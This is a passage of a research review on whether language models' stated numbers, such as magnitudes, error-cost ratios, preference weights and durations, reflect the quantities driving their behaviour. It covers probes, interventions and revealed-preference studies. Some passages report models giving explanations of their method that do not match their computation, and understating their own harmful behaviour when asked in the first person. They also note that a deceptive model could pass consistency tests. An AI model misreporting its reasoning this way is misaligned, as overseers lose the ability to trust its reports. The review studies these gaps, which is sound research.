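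With a median error of 2.3%, the probe can't reliably tell 570 from 580. Half of its estimates for 570 would fall outside the range from 557 to 583, which includes 580. On the logarithmic scale, the two numbers are 0.025 apart, while the median error is 0.033. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is 0.049 for each error and 0.069 for the difference between two estimates. The probe would then put 570 and 580 in the right order about 64% of the time. For it to be right 95% of the time, the numbers would have to be about 8% apart, such as 570 and 617. With a 19% error, it would order 570 and 580 correctly 52% of the time.

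Under the same assumptions, Mistral's probe should be right about 92% of the time when two numbers differ by 7%. But across the models, Yuchi and colleagues found that comparing the probes' estimates was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. This may be because the probes make some large errors that the median doesn't reflect, or because they consistently overestimate numbers in one notation relative to the other.

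The probe's R² on the synthetic questions was above 0.998, but this is weak evidence of precision because the numbers range from 10 to almost a billion. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, a probe that detected only the number of digits would have an R² of about 0.99. The probes also transferred poorly between notations. One trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary decimals. A probe trained on both notations worked for both, but it read scientific notation best from layers near the end of the network, which Yuchi and colleagues suspect is too late for the model to use the magnitude in its comparison.

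### Which number is larger

Another linear probe used the activations at the last token of the question to predict which number was larger. It was right at least 93% of the time in every open model. The table gives accuracies in per cent, including those after the fine-tuning described below.

| Model | Stated answer | Probe | Stated answer after fine-tuning | Stated answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
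|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

The probe could succeed even if the network never compares the numbers, because a linear probe can subtract one logarithm from the other if the activations hold both. Yuchi and colleagues therefore trained another probe to predict the ratio of the two numbers from the same activations. In three models, this ratio probe did about as well as the comparison probe, so the comparison probe may only have been subtracting. In the other four, the comparison probe was much better on close pairs, so these networks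 probably do compute which number is larger.

The low accuracy of the stated answers has a simpler cause in at least two models. The prompt showed one solved example before each question, and Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever the numbers were. Swapping the numbers in the example made Llama 2 always choose the first. It was copying the position of the right answer in the example, so its answers did not depend on magnitude. With up to five examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in all the models, but the small models still did little better than guessing on pairs less than about 7% apart.

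The probe was also trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model was given one example. After fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs, the models' stated answers were right 91.6% of the time on average, and Llama 3.1 became more accurate than its own probe. Most of the original gap therefore reflects how little training the models had on the task. The fine-tuned models may not be using the information that the probe reads, since fine-tuning could have taught them another way to compare.

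Two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, did much better without fine-tuning. They were right 94% and 92% of the time, though both fell to between 75% and 85% on pairs less than 7% apart. Yuchi and colleagues had no access to these models' activations, so they couldn't test whether a probe would do better. Neither model reasons at length before it answers. A model that does can first rewrite both numbers in the same notation, and even the small models made no errors when the notation matched.

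### Training with the probe's loss

Across the seven open models, stated answers were more accurate where probes on the first three layers did better. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that early encodings matter more because later layers can still use them. But seven models is a small sample, and at least two of them were ignoring the numbers. Greater capability may also explain both the better early encodings and the better answers. The probe accuracies in the table, which do not come from the early layers alone, have a correlation of only 0.45 with the accuracy of stated answers.

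To test for a causal link, the team fine-tuned the models again with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

total loss = loss on the stated answer + 0.02 × loss of the comparison probe.

The probe read a layer 90% of the way through the network. Unlike earlier work on confidence, which trained only the model's words, this training also had a target inside the network. Average stated accuracy rose from 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8%, a gain of 3.22 percentage points. About half of the total gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Llama 3.1 got slightly worse.

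The extra loss term rewards activations from which the probe can identify the larger number. It does not directly reward correct stated answers, so their improvement suggests that they depend on information similar to what the probe uses. But the training changed weights in many layers and gave the network a second signal about the right answer, so it may have improved the whole comparison, benefiting both the probe and the stated answer. Adding a loss for the magnitude probe brought no improvement, perhaps because that probe already fitted the synthetic numbers well.

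Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the encoding directly, for example by steering the encoded size of one number and checking whether the model then chose it. To run such an experiment, researchers must decide what to change, and they disagree about how networks encode numbers.

### Four accounts of the encoding

On the *magnitude* account, a network places numbers along a line, usually a logarithmic one. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Know the Value of Numbers*, tested this with addition problems in Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The predictions of linear probes tracked the logarithms of the numbers closely but were within 1% of the true value less than half the time. When the researchers shifted Mistral's activations along the direction that encoded the result, the model gave a larger sum in up to 73% of cases, so something along that direction affects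 the answer. The test counted any increase as a success, so it does not show that the answer rose by the intended amount.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the model adds using individual digits rather than the whole value. Mistral processes a number one digit at a time, and a probe at the last digit of 5678 can recover roughly the whole value. They gave the model 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activations at the 8 with those from the last digit of 9999. If later computation used the whole value encoded there, the sum should have become 11,233. Instead it became 6,913, as if only the 8 had changed to a 9. Replacing the activations at tokens between and after the numbers had almost no effect on the sum, even where probes could recover the numbers' values. The exception was the last token, where the model seems to store its result.

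Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that networks encode each digit separately. They started from the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100, whereas a model relying on a noisy magnitude would more often miss by a small amount. They also asked it to compare numbers that differed in one digit, using a different prompt from Yuchi and colleagues. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model encoded only magnitude, errors should have become much rarer as the difference grew.

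Their probes map each digit to a point on a circle, with 0 next to 9. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of about 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases they recovered fewer than 20%. Probes that mapped the whole value to a point on a single circle recovered under 1%.

Levy and Geva then changed one digit inside Llama 3 8B while it completed sums such as "375 + 0 =". Moving the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle should turn 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close one in about half. A comparable intervention on linear magnitude produced the exact answer less than 1% of the time. The digit code therefore affects the answer, though Levy and Geva allow that the network may also hold other codes.

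In a third account, models represent numbers as combinations of waves. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it carries the last digit, while a wave with a period of 1,000 shows roughly where a number lies between 0 and 999. Together they identify the number, as the hands of a clock identify the time. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe based on such waves and applied it to models' input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. In nearly all the models they tried, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was almost perfectly accurate on numbers it had not been trained on. It failed on OLMo 2 32B, but that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate arithmetic does not require this pattern.

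In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors for these four numbers to fit the wave pattern, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is a small but direct intervention on the encoding.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found the same pattern in most layers and in ordinary text. They also trained probes to read the correct result of a calculation. In one set of tests, a probe on at least one layer found the correct product in 26% of the cases where the model's stated product was wrong. Testing many layers gives the probes several chances to succeed, so this figure may overstate how often the model had the answer available. When the researchers steered activations toward the pattern for the right result, they corrected up to 30% of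 multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because they had to supply the right result and intervened in the upper layers, close to the output, the experiment shows that the later layers can turn the pattern into an answer, but not that the model had already worked it out.

These accounts overlap. A wave with a period of 10 is a circular code for the last digit, and one with a very long period is hard to distinguish from a magnitude. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) attributes 55% to 63% of the variation in distance between the network's representations of numbers to logarithmic magnitude, and 8% to 15% to the number of digits. But a component that accounts for little of the variation can still determine the answer, especially when the task requires an exact number.

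Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* that models blend a number's value with its written form. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Distance on a logarithmic scale explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings. Edit distance, which counts how many characters must change to turn one number into the other, explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The share explained by edit distance rose to 31% when they wrote each number inside "str()", which marks text in some programming languages, and fell to 16% when they used "int()", which marks whole numbers.

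### Different codes for different outputs

A network that encodes a number in several ways can use different codes for different outputs. Suppose it encodes 570 both as a rough magnitude and as the digits 5, 7 and 0. It needs the digits to repeat the number, because the magnitude is too imprecise, but it could judge whether 570 is larger than 1,000 from the magnitude alone. Multiplying the encoded magnitude by ten would then reverse the comparison, while the network would still repeat "570". Changing the encoded digit 7 to a 2 would make the network repeat "520" without affecting the comparison. Together, these results would be a double dissociation between the stated number and the comparison.

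Existing experiments each cover part of this. Levy and Geva changed digits and recorded the repeated number, while Zhu and colleagues intervened along a magnitude direction and recorded sums. Neither team recorded both a repeated number and a comparison under the same intervention.

Models' similarity ratings for numbers blend value with written form, and their choices can be checked for the same blend. Marjieh and colleagues told models that they needed a compound at a concentration of about 785 parts per million and asked them to choose the closer of two test tubes, such as 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. The ratings suggest that GPT-4o should be misled more easily than Llama 3.1 70B, because edit distance explained 36% of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings and 11% in Llama's. But GPT-4o chose the wrong tube in only 0.02% of the three-digit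 cases, while Llama did so in 11%. The encoding behind a model's stated similarities may therefore be a poor guide to the encoding behind its choices. This evidence is weaker than an intervention would provide, because mentioning a concentration might also have changed how GPT-4o encoded the numbers.

Models may compare some quantities without using an accurate magnitude. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were close. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true ratio explained only 2% of the variance in how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The true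 ratio explained so little partly because it hardly varies within such a narrow range, but the cues also explained more across all the lengths (82% against 69%).

Sasaki and colleagues then changed the parts of the activations aligned with each cue, and the answers shifted as expected. If the small models treat scientific notation similarly, they might compare 5.7 with 580 and check which number has a power of ten, without putting the two numbers on a common scale. A probe could then find an accurate magnitude that the model does not use to answer.

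### A stated method for addition

Several codes can also contribute to one answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit. If the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer can only be 95.

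When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The company also says its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model might also do something like carrying that the trace missed.

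The model's stated method does not match its computation, but its stated number, 95, came from the paths that Anthropic traced. The stated quantity is therefore not decoupled from the quantity that drives behaviour. The mismatch does mean that asking a model how it arrived at a number, such as a confidence of 80%, is an unreliable way to find out which internal quantity the number reflects.

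## Error costs: the trade-off a model reports and the one its choices imply

Researchers can also ask a model how much worse one kind of error is than another, then compare its answer with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical diagnosis. They inferred the quantity driving the models' behaviour, a ratio between the costs of two errors, from the models' choices, without access to activations.

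The four tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, the team used one prompt to ask for the probability of the condition and a separate prompt to ask whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it could not make a decision, the team counted that as deferring. Otherwise, they counted its decision as diagnosing or clearing the patient.

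### From choices to a cost ratio

The loss function has three costs. A false alarm costs c_FP, a missed illness costs c_FN, and deferring costs c_defer whether or not the patient is ill. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the patient is ill with probability p, the expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP
clear: p × c_FN
defer: c_defer.

Only the ratios between costs affect which option is best, so we can set c_FP to 1 and write r for the cost of a missed illness. Without deferral, diagnosing is better when 1 − p < r × p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + r). If a model states r = 19 but acts on r = 4, its stated ratio implies a threshold of 5%, but it diagnoses only above 20%. For a patient with a 10% chance of illness, the stated ratio gives an expected cost of 0.9 for diagnosing and 1.9 for clearing, so the model should diagnose. Under the ratio it acts on, the expected cost of clearing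 is only 0.4, so it clears the patient.

Deferral changes which decisions carry information about r. If deferring costs 0.4 and r is 4, the best policy is to clear patients whose probability of illness is below 10%, diagnose those above 60% and defer on the rest. Raising r to 19 lowers the first boundary to about 2% but leaves the second at 60%, because the choice between diagnosing and deferring doesn't involve missed illnesses. The decisions of a model that rarely clears anyone therefore reveal little about how it weighs a missed illness.

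Real choices are not perfectly consistent, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a discrete-choice model, a standard tool in economics. In their version, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(−expected cost), and the fitting procedure finds the costs that make the observed decisions most probable. If a false alarm costs 5, a missed illness costs 20 and p is 30%, the expected costs are 3.5 for diagnosing and 6 for clearing. With only these two options, the formula gives a 92% chance of diagnosing. Costs of 1 and 4 have the same ratio but give only a 62% chance. The ratio sets the threshold for diagnosing, and the overall size of the costs measures how consistently the AI model keeps to that threshold.

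### How often each description matched

The team obtained the self-reported costs by asking each model for three numbers, either for the condition in general or for a particular patient. They then combined each set of costs with the model's stated probabilities to find the best option, and counted how often the model had chosen it. The table gives the percentage of matches.

| Model | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, per patient | Costs inferred from choices |
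|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 |

The self-reports generally weighted a missed illness more heavily against a false alarm than the models' choices implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models can't accurately describe the trade-off behind their decisions.

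The inferred costs have an advantage because the team fitted them to the same decisions used for scoring. Ordinary overfitting should be slight, since three costs are too few to fit individual patients. But unlike the self-reported costs, the inferred costs can adapt to whatever a model does most often. On diabetes, they matched 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while the self-reported costs matched none, probably because the model deferred on nearly every patient. If so, the rule "always defer" would score just as well, and the decisions would contain almost no information about r. Without diabetes, the self-reported costs match 32% of the model's decisions on average and the inferred costs match 77%, still a large gap.

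The results for the other models are less one-sided than the averages. The general self-reports matched decisions better than the inferred costs in 3 of the 16 combinations of model and task (GPT-5 with high reasoning on crying, and Llama on crying and fever). This can happen because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of the decisions rather than the number of matches. Llama's inferred costs matched only 61% of its decisions, so neither set of costs fits its decisions well. A fairer comparison would score both sets on new patients, alongside a rule that always picks the model's most common option.

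### Two prompts about different things

The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem than the fitting. The self-report prompt told the model that it was helping to design a clinical decision support system, and asked what the relative costs *should* be. A model could answer that question sincerely and well but apply different costs in its own decisions. The gap would then be between the trade-off it recommends and the one it makes, which is worth knowing about but is not a failure of self-description.

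The question in the decision prompt was whether the patient was "likely" to have the condition, with no mention of treatment or consequences. If a model treats "likely" as "more than 50%", it will answer yes when its probability is above 50% and no otherwise, and its forced answers will imply that both errors are equally bad. It could still, without contradiction, rate missing heart disease as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Deferral has a similar problem, because the self-report prompt described it as sending the patient for further testing, while in the decision prompt the only question was whether the model could decide.

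In another condition, the team removed part of this ambiguity by stating the three costs in the decision prompt. The implied ratios usually moved toward the stated ones but often fell short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Because the prompt supplied the costs, the word "should" can't explain these mismatches, though the prompt also asked whether the patient was "likely" to be ill, which may have affected the decisions.

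Newer models seem to do better when the decision is clearly about action. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models to make decisions such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. They expressed the same trade-off in three ways. One prompt gave a probability threshold of 5%, another said that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that gains 19 points or loses 1. They did the same for thresholds of 10%, 20% and 33.3%. Weaker models used different thresholds depending on the wording, and often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. The strongest models mostly used the same threshold across wordings, and GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds. This suggests that difficulty turning a penalty into a threshold, one possible reason for the poor abstention decisions described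 earlier, is a limitation of weaker models.

### The stated probability as the belief

To infer costs from choices, researchers need to know the probability the model acted on. Yamin and colleagues used the probability the model stated. If that number is distorted, the inferred costs will be distorted too.

Suppose a model reports a ratio of 19 and applies it to its internal probability, so it diagnoses above 5%. When it states a probability, it multiplies the odds by 4.75, so an internal 5% (odds of 1 to 19) becomes a stated 20% (odds of 1 to 4). An observer will see it diagnose above a stated 20% and infer a ratio of 4. The model reported its ratio accurately, but its stated probabilities misled the observer. An observer who has only the model's choices and stated probabilities can't distinguish it from a model that misreports its ratio.

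The team checked how much the inferred ratios depend on the stated probabilities.

- Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median inferred ratios by at most 2.5%.
- Replacing each probability with the average of five repeated answers changed them by less than 2%.
- Asking for the probability in a prompt that also stated the costs changed the inferred ratios little for three of the models, but more for Llama. Its median change in the ratio of missed illness to false alarm was 0.59, compared with 0.12 to 0.20 for the others.

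These checks mostly rule out random error as the explanation. A distortion that affects every answer in the same way would still pass all three, since averaging five inflated probabilities gives another inflated probability.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, tests whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a decision. It uses the same four models and tasks. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition, then also knowing the decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill. It did help, in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the prediction error by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of GPT-5, and 15% for Llama. The effect remained after the probabilities were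 recalibrated, so a distorted scale can't fully explain it. A noisy report of a single belief could, just as it could explain why the two measures of confidence each helped to predict abstention.

The second test is whether choices shift toward diagnosis as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated even the weak version of this condition. But neither test can detect a distorted scale that preserves the order of the probabilities, and that kind of distortion would bias an inferred cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues compare a pass to a failure to falsify the report, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver would also pass.

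Other evidence supports using the stated probability, at least for strong models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of? (2025)* found that models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The analysis assumed only that models prefer more profit to less, so it allowed for a wide range of attitudes to risk.

Smolin and Wilder ran a more demanding test, which made predictions on cases held out from the fitting. They asked a model 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about decisions, and assumed that one hidden number underlies all the answers. For capable models, the number inferred from one group of answers ranked the answers in the other group correctly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all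 the other answers combined. Allowing a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. The scale of the hidden number comes from the stated probability, so the stated probability could in principle still be distorted. But GPT-5.6 Terra also came close to the thresholds it was given, which would be a coincidence if its stated probabilities were badly distorted.

### What changes when the prompt supplies a probability

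Yamin and colleagues also repeated the diagnostic decisions with a probability in the prompt. In one condition, this was the model's own estimate from a separate run. The models then deferred less, and the inferred cost of deferring rose, although seeing the estimate should have changed little if they had already based their decisions on it. The decisions also became much more regular. Newly fitted costs matched 100% of the decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning, up from 74.6%, and 94.5% of DeepSeek-R1's, up from 73.1%.

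In another condition, the prompt gave a reference probability calculated from patient data or from a clinician's model of the illness. The team predicted how much each model's losses should fall if the reference probability corrected the model's beliefs but left its error costs unchanged. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75, but those predictions used the same decisions they were meant to explain. When the prompt stated the costs, predictions that changed only the costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the results.

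Yamin and colleagues conclude that giving a model a probability also changes its effective preferences, so that deferring seems to become more costly relative to diagnostic errors. The wording of the prompt could explain this more simply, without any change in how the model weighs those costs. A model that has just read that the probability is 12% can easily decide whether the patient is "likely" to be ill, so it has less reason to say that it can't decide.

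The result also casts doubt on the original cost estimates. If the models did not base their first decisions on the probabilities they stated, that mismatch distorted the fitted costs. When the prompt gives the probability, it is much safer to assume that the model acts on it, so the costs inferred in that condition are a better standard for judging self-reports.

### Models trained to hold known weights

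Researchers can instead give a model a trade-off that they know in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For example, Macbeth chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100 and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

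The team used new choices by the models to estimate the weights they had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The team then asked the models, in separate contexts, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The weights were random, so the models could not infer them from common sense, and they had no record of their choices to consult.

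| Correlation between reported and learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without fine-tuning on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

This is good evidence that a model can report a quantity it learned only through choices. The correlations after the second round of training approach the highest that researchers have found for people, about 0.80.

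But the results contradict the finding on error costs less directly than they might seem to, because a report can correlate with the weights just by getting their direction right. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a model that reports only the sign of each weight will reach a correlation of 0.87 if every sign is right, and 0.54 if 81% are. In the example of r = 19 and r = 4, the error is in the size, since a missed illness is worse than a false alarm under both ratios. A correlation across many such trade-offs could be high even if every stated ratio were several times too large. Combining the two methods would settle this. Researchers could train a model on decisions that follow a ratio of 4, then ask which ratio it uses.

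The second round of training also improved reports about weights the models had not learned through fine-tuning. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. Common sense could help here, since what a model has learned about the cereal Jean Valjean would like can shape both its choices and its reports.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a right answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test items. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' answers about themselves gave 0.35. The models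 seem to have known mostly about AI assistants in general, and little about themselves in particular. The one consistent effect of asking in the first person was to lower the stated rates of harmful behaviour.

### Whether the report reads the weights behind the choices

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught the models, as a side effect, to describe the weights without inspecting how they choose. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say the study has strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but they also caution that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge. If so, the network holds one copy of the weights for choosing and another for reporting. The two would agree after training, but changing one later might not change the other.

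In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the difference inside open models. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices for 100 characters and compared two stages of training.

| Training step | Correlation of learned with intended weights | Correlation of reported with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the first stage, the model made most choices correctly, but its reports of what those choices depended on had little accuracy. The reports became accurate later, without any training on reports. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to make the choices, but their reports stayed inaccurate, and the reports from the 4B and 8B versions were negatively correlated with the learned weights.

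Where in the network a model stores its learned weights seems to affect whether it can report them. Removing the fine-tuning layer by layer disrupted the later version of the 32B model five or six layers earlier in the network than the first version. The 14B model could not report its weights after ordinary fine-tuning, but restricting the training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for its existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it.

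They then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, starting one model in each pair from the early stage and the other from the late stage. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to choices and how much it contributed to reports. The average cosine similarity between these two sets of contributions was 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. Accurate reports therefore tend to share more parts with choices, although 0.34 is far from complete overlap. Every accurate model also started from the late stage, so some of the difference may come from other effects of longer training.

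### How the question is asked

Many studies compare a model's stated preferences with its revealed preferences, the ones its choices imply. The size of the gap depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in dilemmas where the values conflict. They ranked the values by each method and measured the correlation between the rankings.

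When the abstract questions and the dilemmas both offered only two options, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" and "depends" and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. Forcing an answer can make a very weak preference look like a commitment, which the model's choices then seem to contradict. But when the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they gave so many neutral answers that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. In the diagnosis study, deferral similarly removes decisions that researchers could use to infer how much weight a model gives to a missed illness.

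Some apparent gaps arise because the two questions are about different things. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, report that small changes to a prompt often reverse a model's choice. In one example, the model is first asked whether *people* put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. It is then told that it is Peter, who earns $80,000, and asked which of two women he likes. A model could truthfully say yes about people in general and still choose the richer woman as Peter. Asking a model what error costs "should" be creates the same difficulty.

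A gap between a model's reports and its choices can also appear because only one of the two measures involves comparing outcomes. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models (2026)* examined how ten models said they felt about winning and losing money. When the models rated each outcome by itself, they reported stronger feelings about gains than losses, but most models' choices showed no such asymmetry. The asymmetry in the ratings disappeared when the models rated outcomes in comparison with others. The gap therefore came at least partly from comparing isolated ratings with choices, which always involve alternatives.

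## Language models asked how long something took

Durations differ from the other quantities because a language model has no direct signal of passing time. If an operator pauses a model for an hour between two tokens, the later activations will be the same as without the pause unless a timestamp appears in the text, because the next token depends only on the text so far. In a recurrent network trained on a timing task, by contrast, each step stands for a fixed amount of time.

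A language model does have the order and number of tokens in its context, any timestamps there, and what people have written about how long things take. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, express the link between tokens and time as

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

A network can encode the number of tokens, but the seconds per token depend on the hardware and how busy it is. Generating 200 tokens of code, for example, might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card (Garikaparthi 2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*). The rate is even less certain for text from a user, who may have typed it slowly or pasted it in.

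When a language model states a wrong duration, its report may be decoupled from an internal estimate of time that drives its behaviour, or the model may have no such estimate and the stated duration may be a learned guess.

### Estimates before and after the work

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing code, summarising a document or solving a word problem. Most took between 1 and 90 seconds. The models estimated the duration before each task and again afterwards.

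| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time, before | Correlation with actual time, before | Typical estimate after, with actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 | 32 s for 19 s |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 | 42 s for 8 s |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 30 s for 27 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | Not reported |

OLMo's estimates after the task were nearly right on average, but this is not evidence of a clock, because a model that always answers "30 seconds" will be close to the average for tasks that average 27 seconds, whether a particular task took 5 seconds or 90. On hardware twice as fast, the same answer would be wrong by a factor of two. Estimates based on a clock would be longer for longer tasks. The paper cites a correlation of −0.06 as evidence that OLMo's estimates were not, but its table gives that figure for the estimates made before the tasks, so it is less clear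 how the estimates made afterwards varied.

A positive correlation between estimated and actual times isn't enough to show that a model has an internal clock. GPT-5's correlation of 0.55 comes from estimates made before any time had passed, so it must reflect the task descriptions. After a task, the prompt showed the model its answer, and the model could have estimated the time from the answer's length, since longer answers usually take longer to produce. The prompt did not include the hidden reasoning that GPT-5 produces before answering, which can take up much of the time.

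When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times. He attributes this to the work taking longer, which brought the actual time closer to the estimates. He also reports that Qwen3-8B's estimates don't account for the time it spends on explicit reasoning, but his figures don't quite fit that claim. Reasoning multiplied Qwen's output by three to five, while the ratio of estimated to actual time fell only from 0.78 to 0.59. If time rose in proportion to output, the estimates must have risen too.

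Garikaparthi also asked four models which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task labelled harder took less time, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of them. He concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two times differed by less than 8% in four of the pairs, and the other three models scored close to 50%. If all four models had guessed independently, at least one would have scored this badly about 12% of the time.

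### When the context contains the time

Newer models can estimate well how long a task took when their context contains evidence of time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as agents, which use tools and can check a clock. After 23 finished tasks, they asked each agent how long it had taken. With the full session in context, Sol's estimates were off by a typical factor of 1.07. Removing timestamps and other time cues from the transcript raised the factor to 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two.

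Along with the time cues, they removed the agents' encrypted reasoning, which had given the agents a record of how much they had thought. This may explain why most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from short science questions, on which an agent does little except think. In an earlier study of 200 runs in each of two agent programs, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated slightly better with the running time than the agents' own reports did (0.91 against 0.86 in Claude Code, 0.52 against 0.48 in Codex).

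Before starting, the agents mostly overestimated how long they would need. But they don't simply repeat human durations, which Garikaparthi suggests the models he tested do. In another preliminary study, Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol about three times longer.

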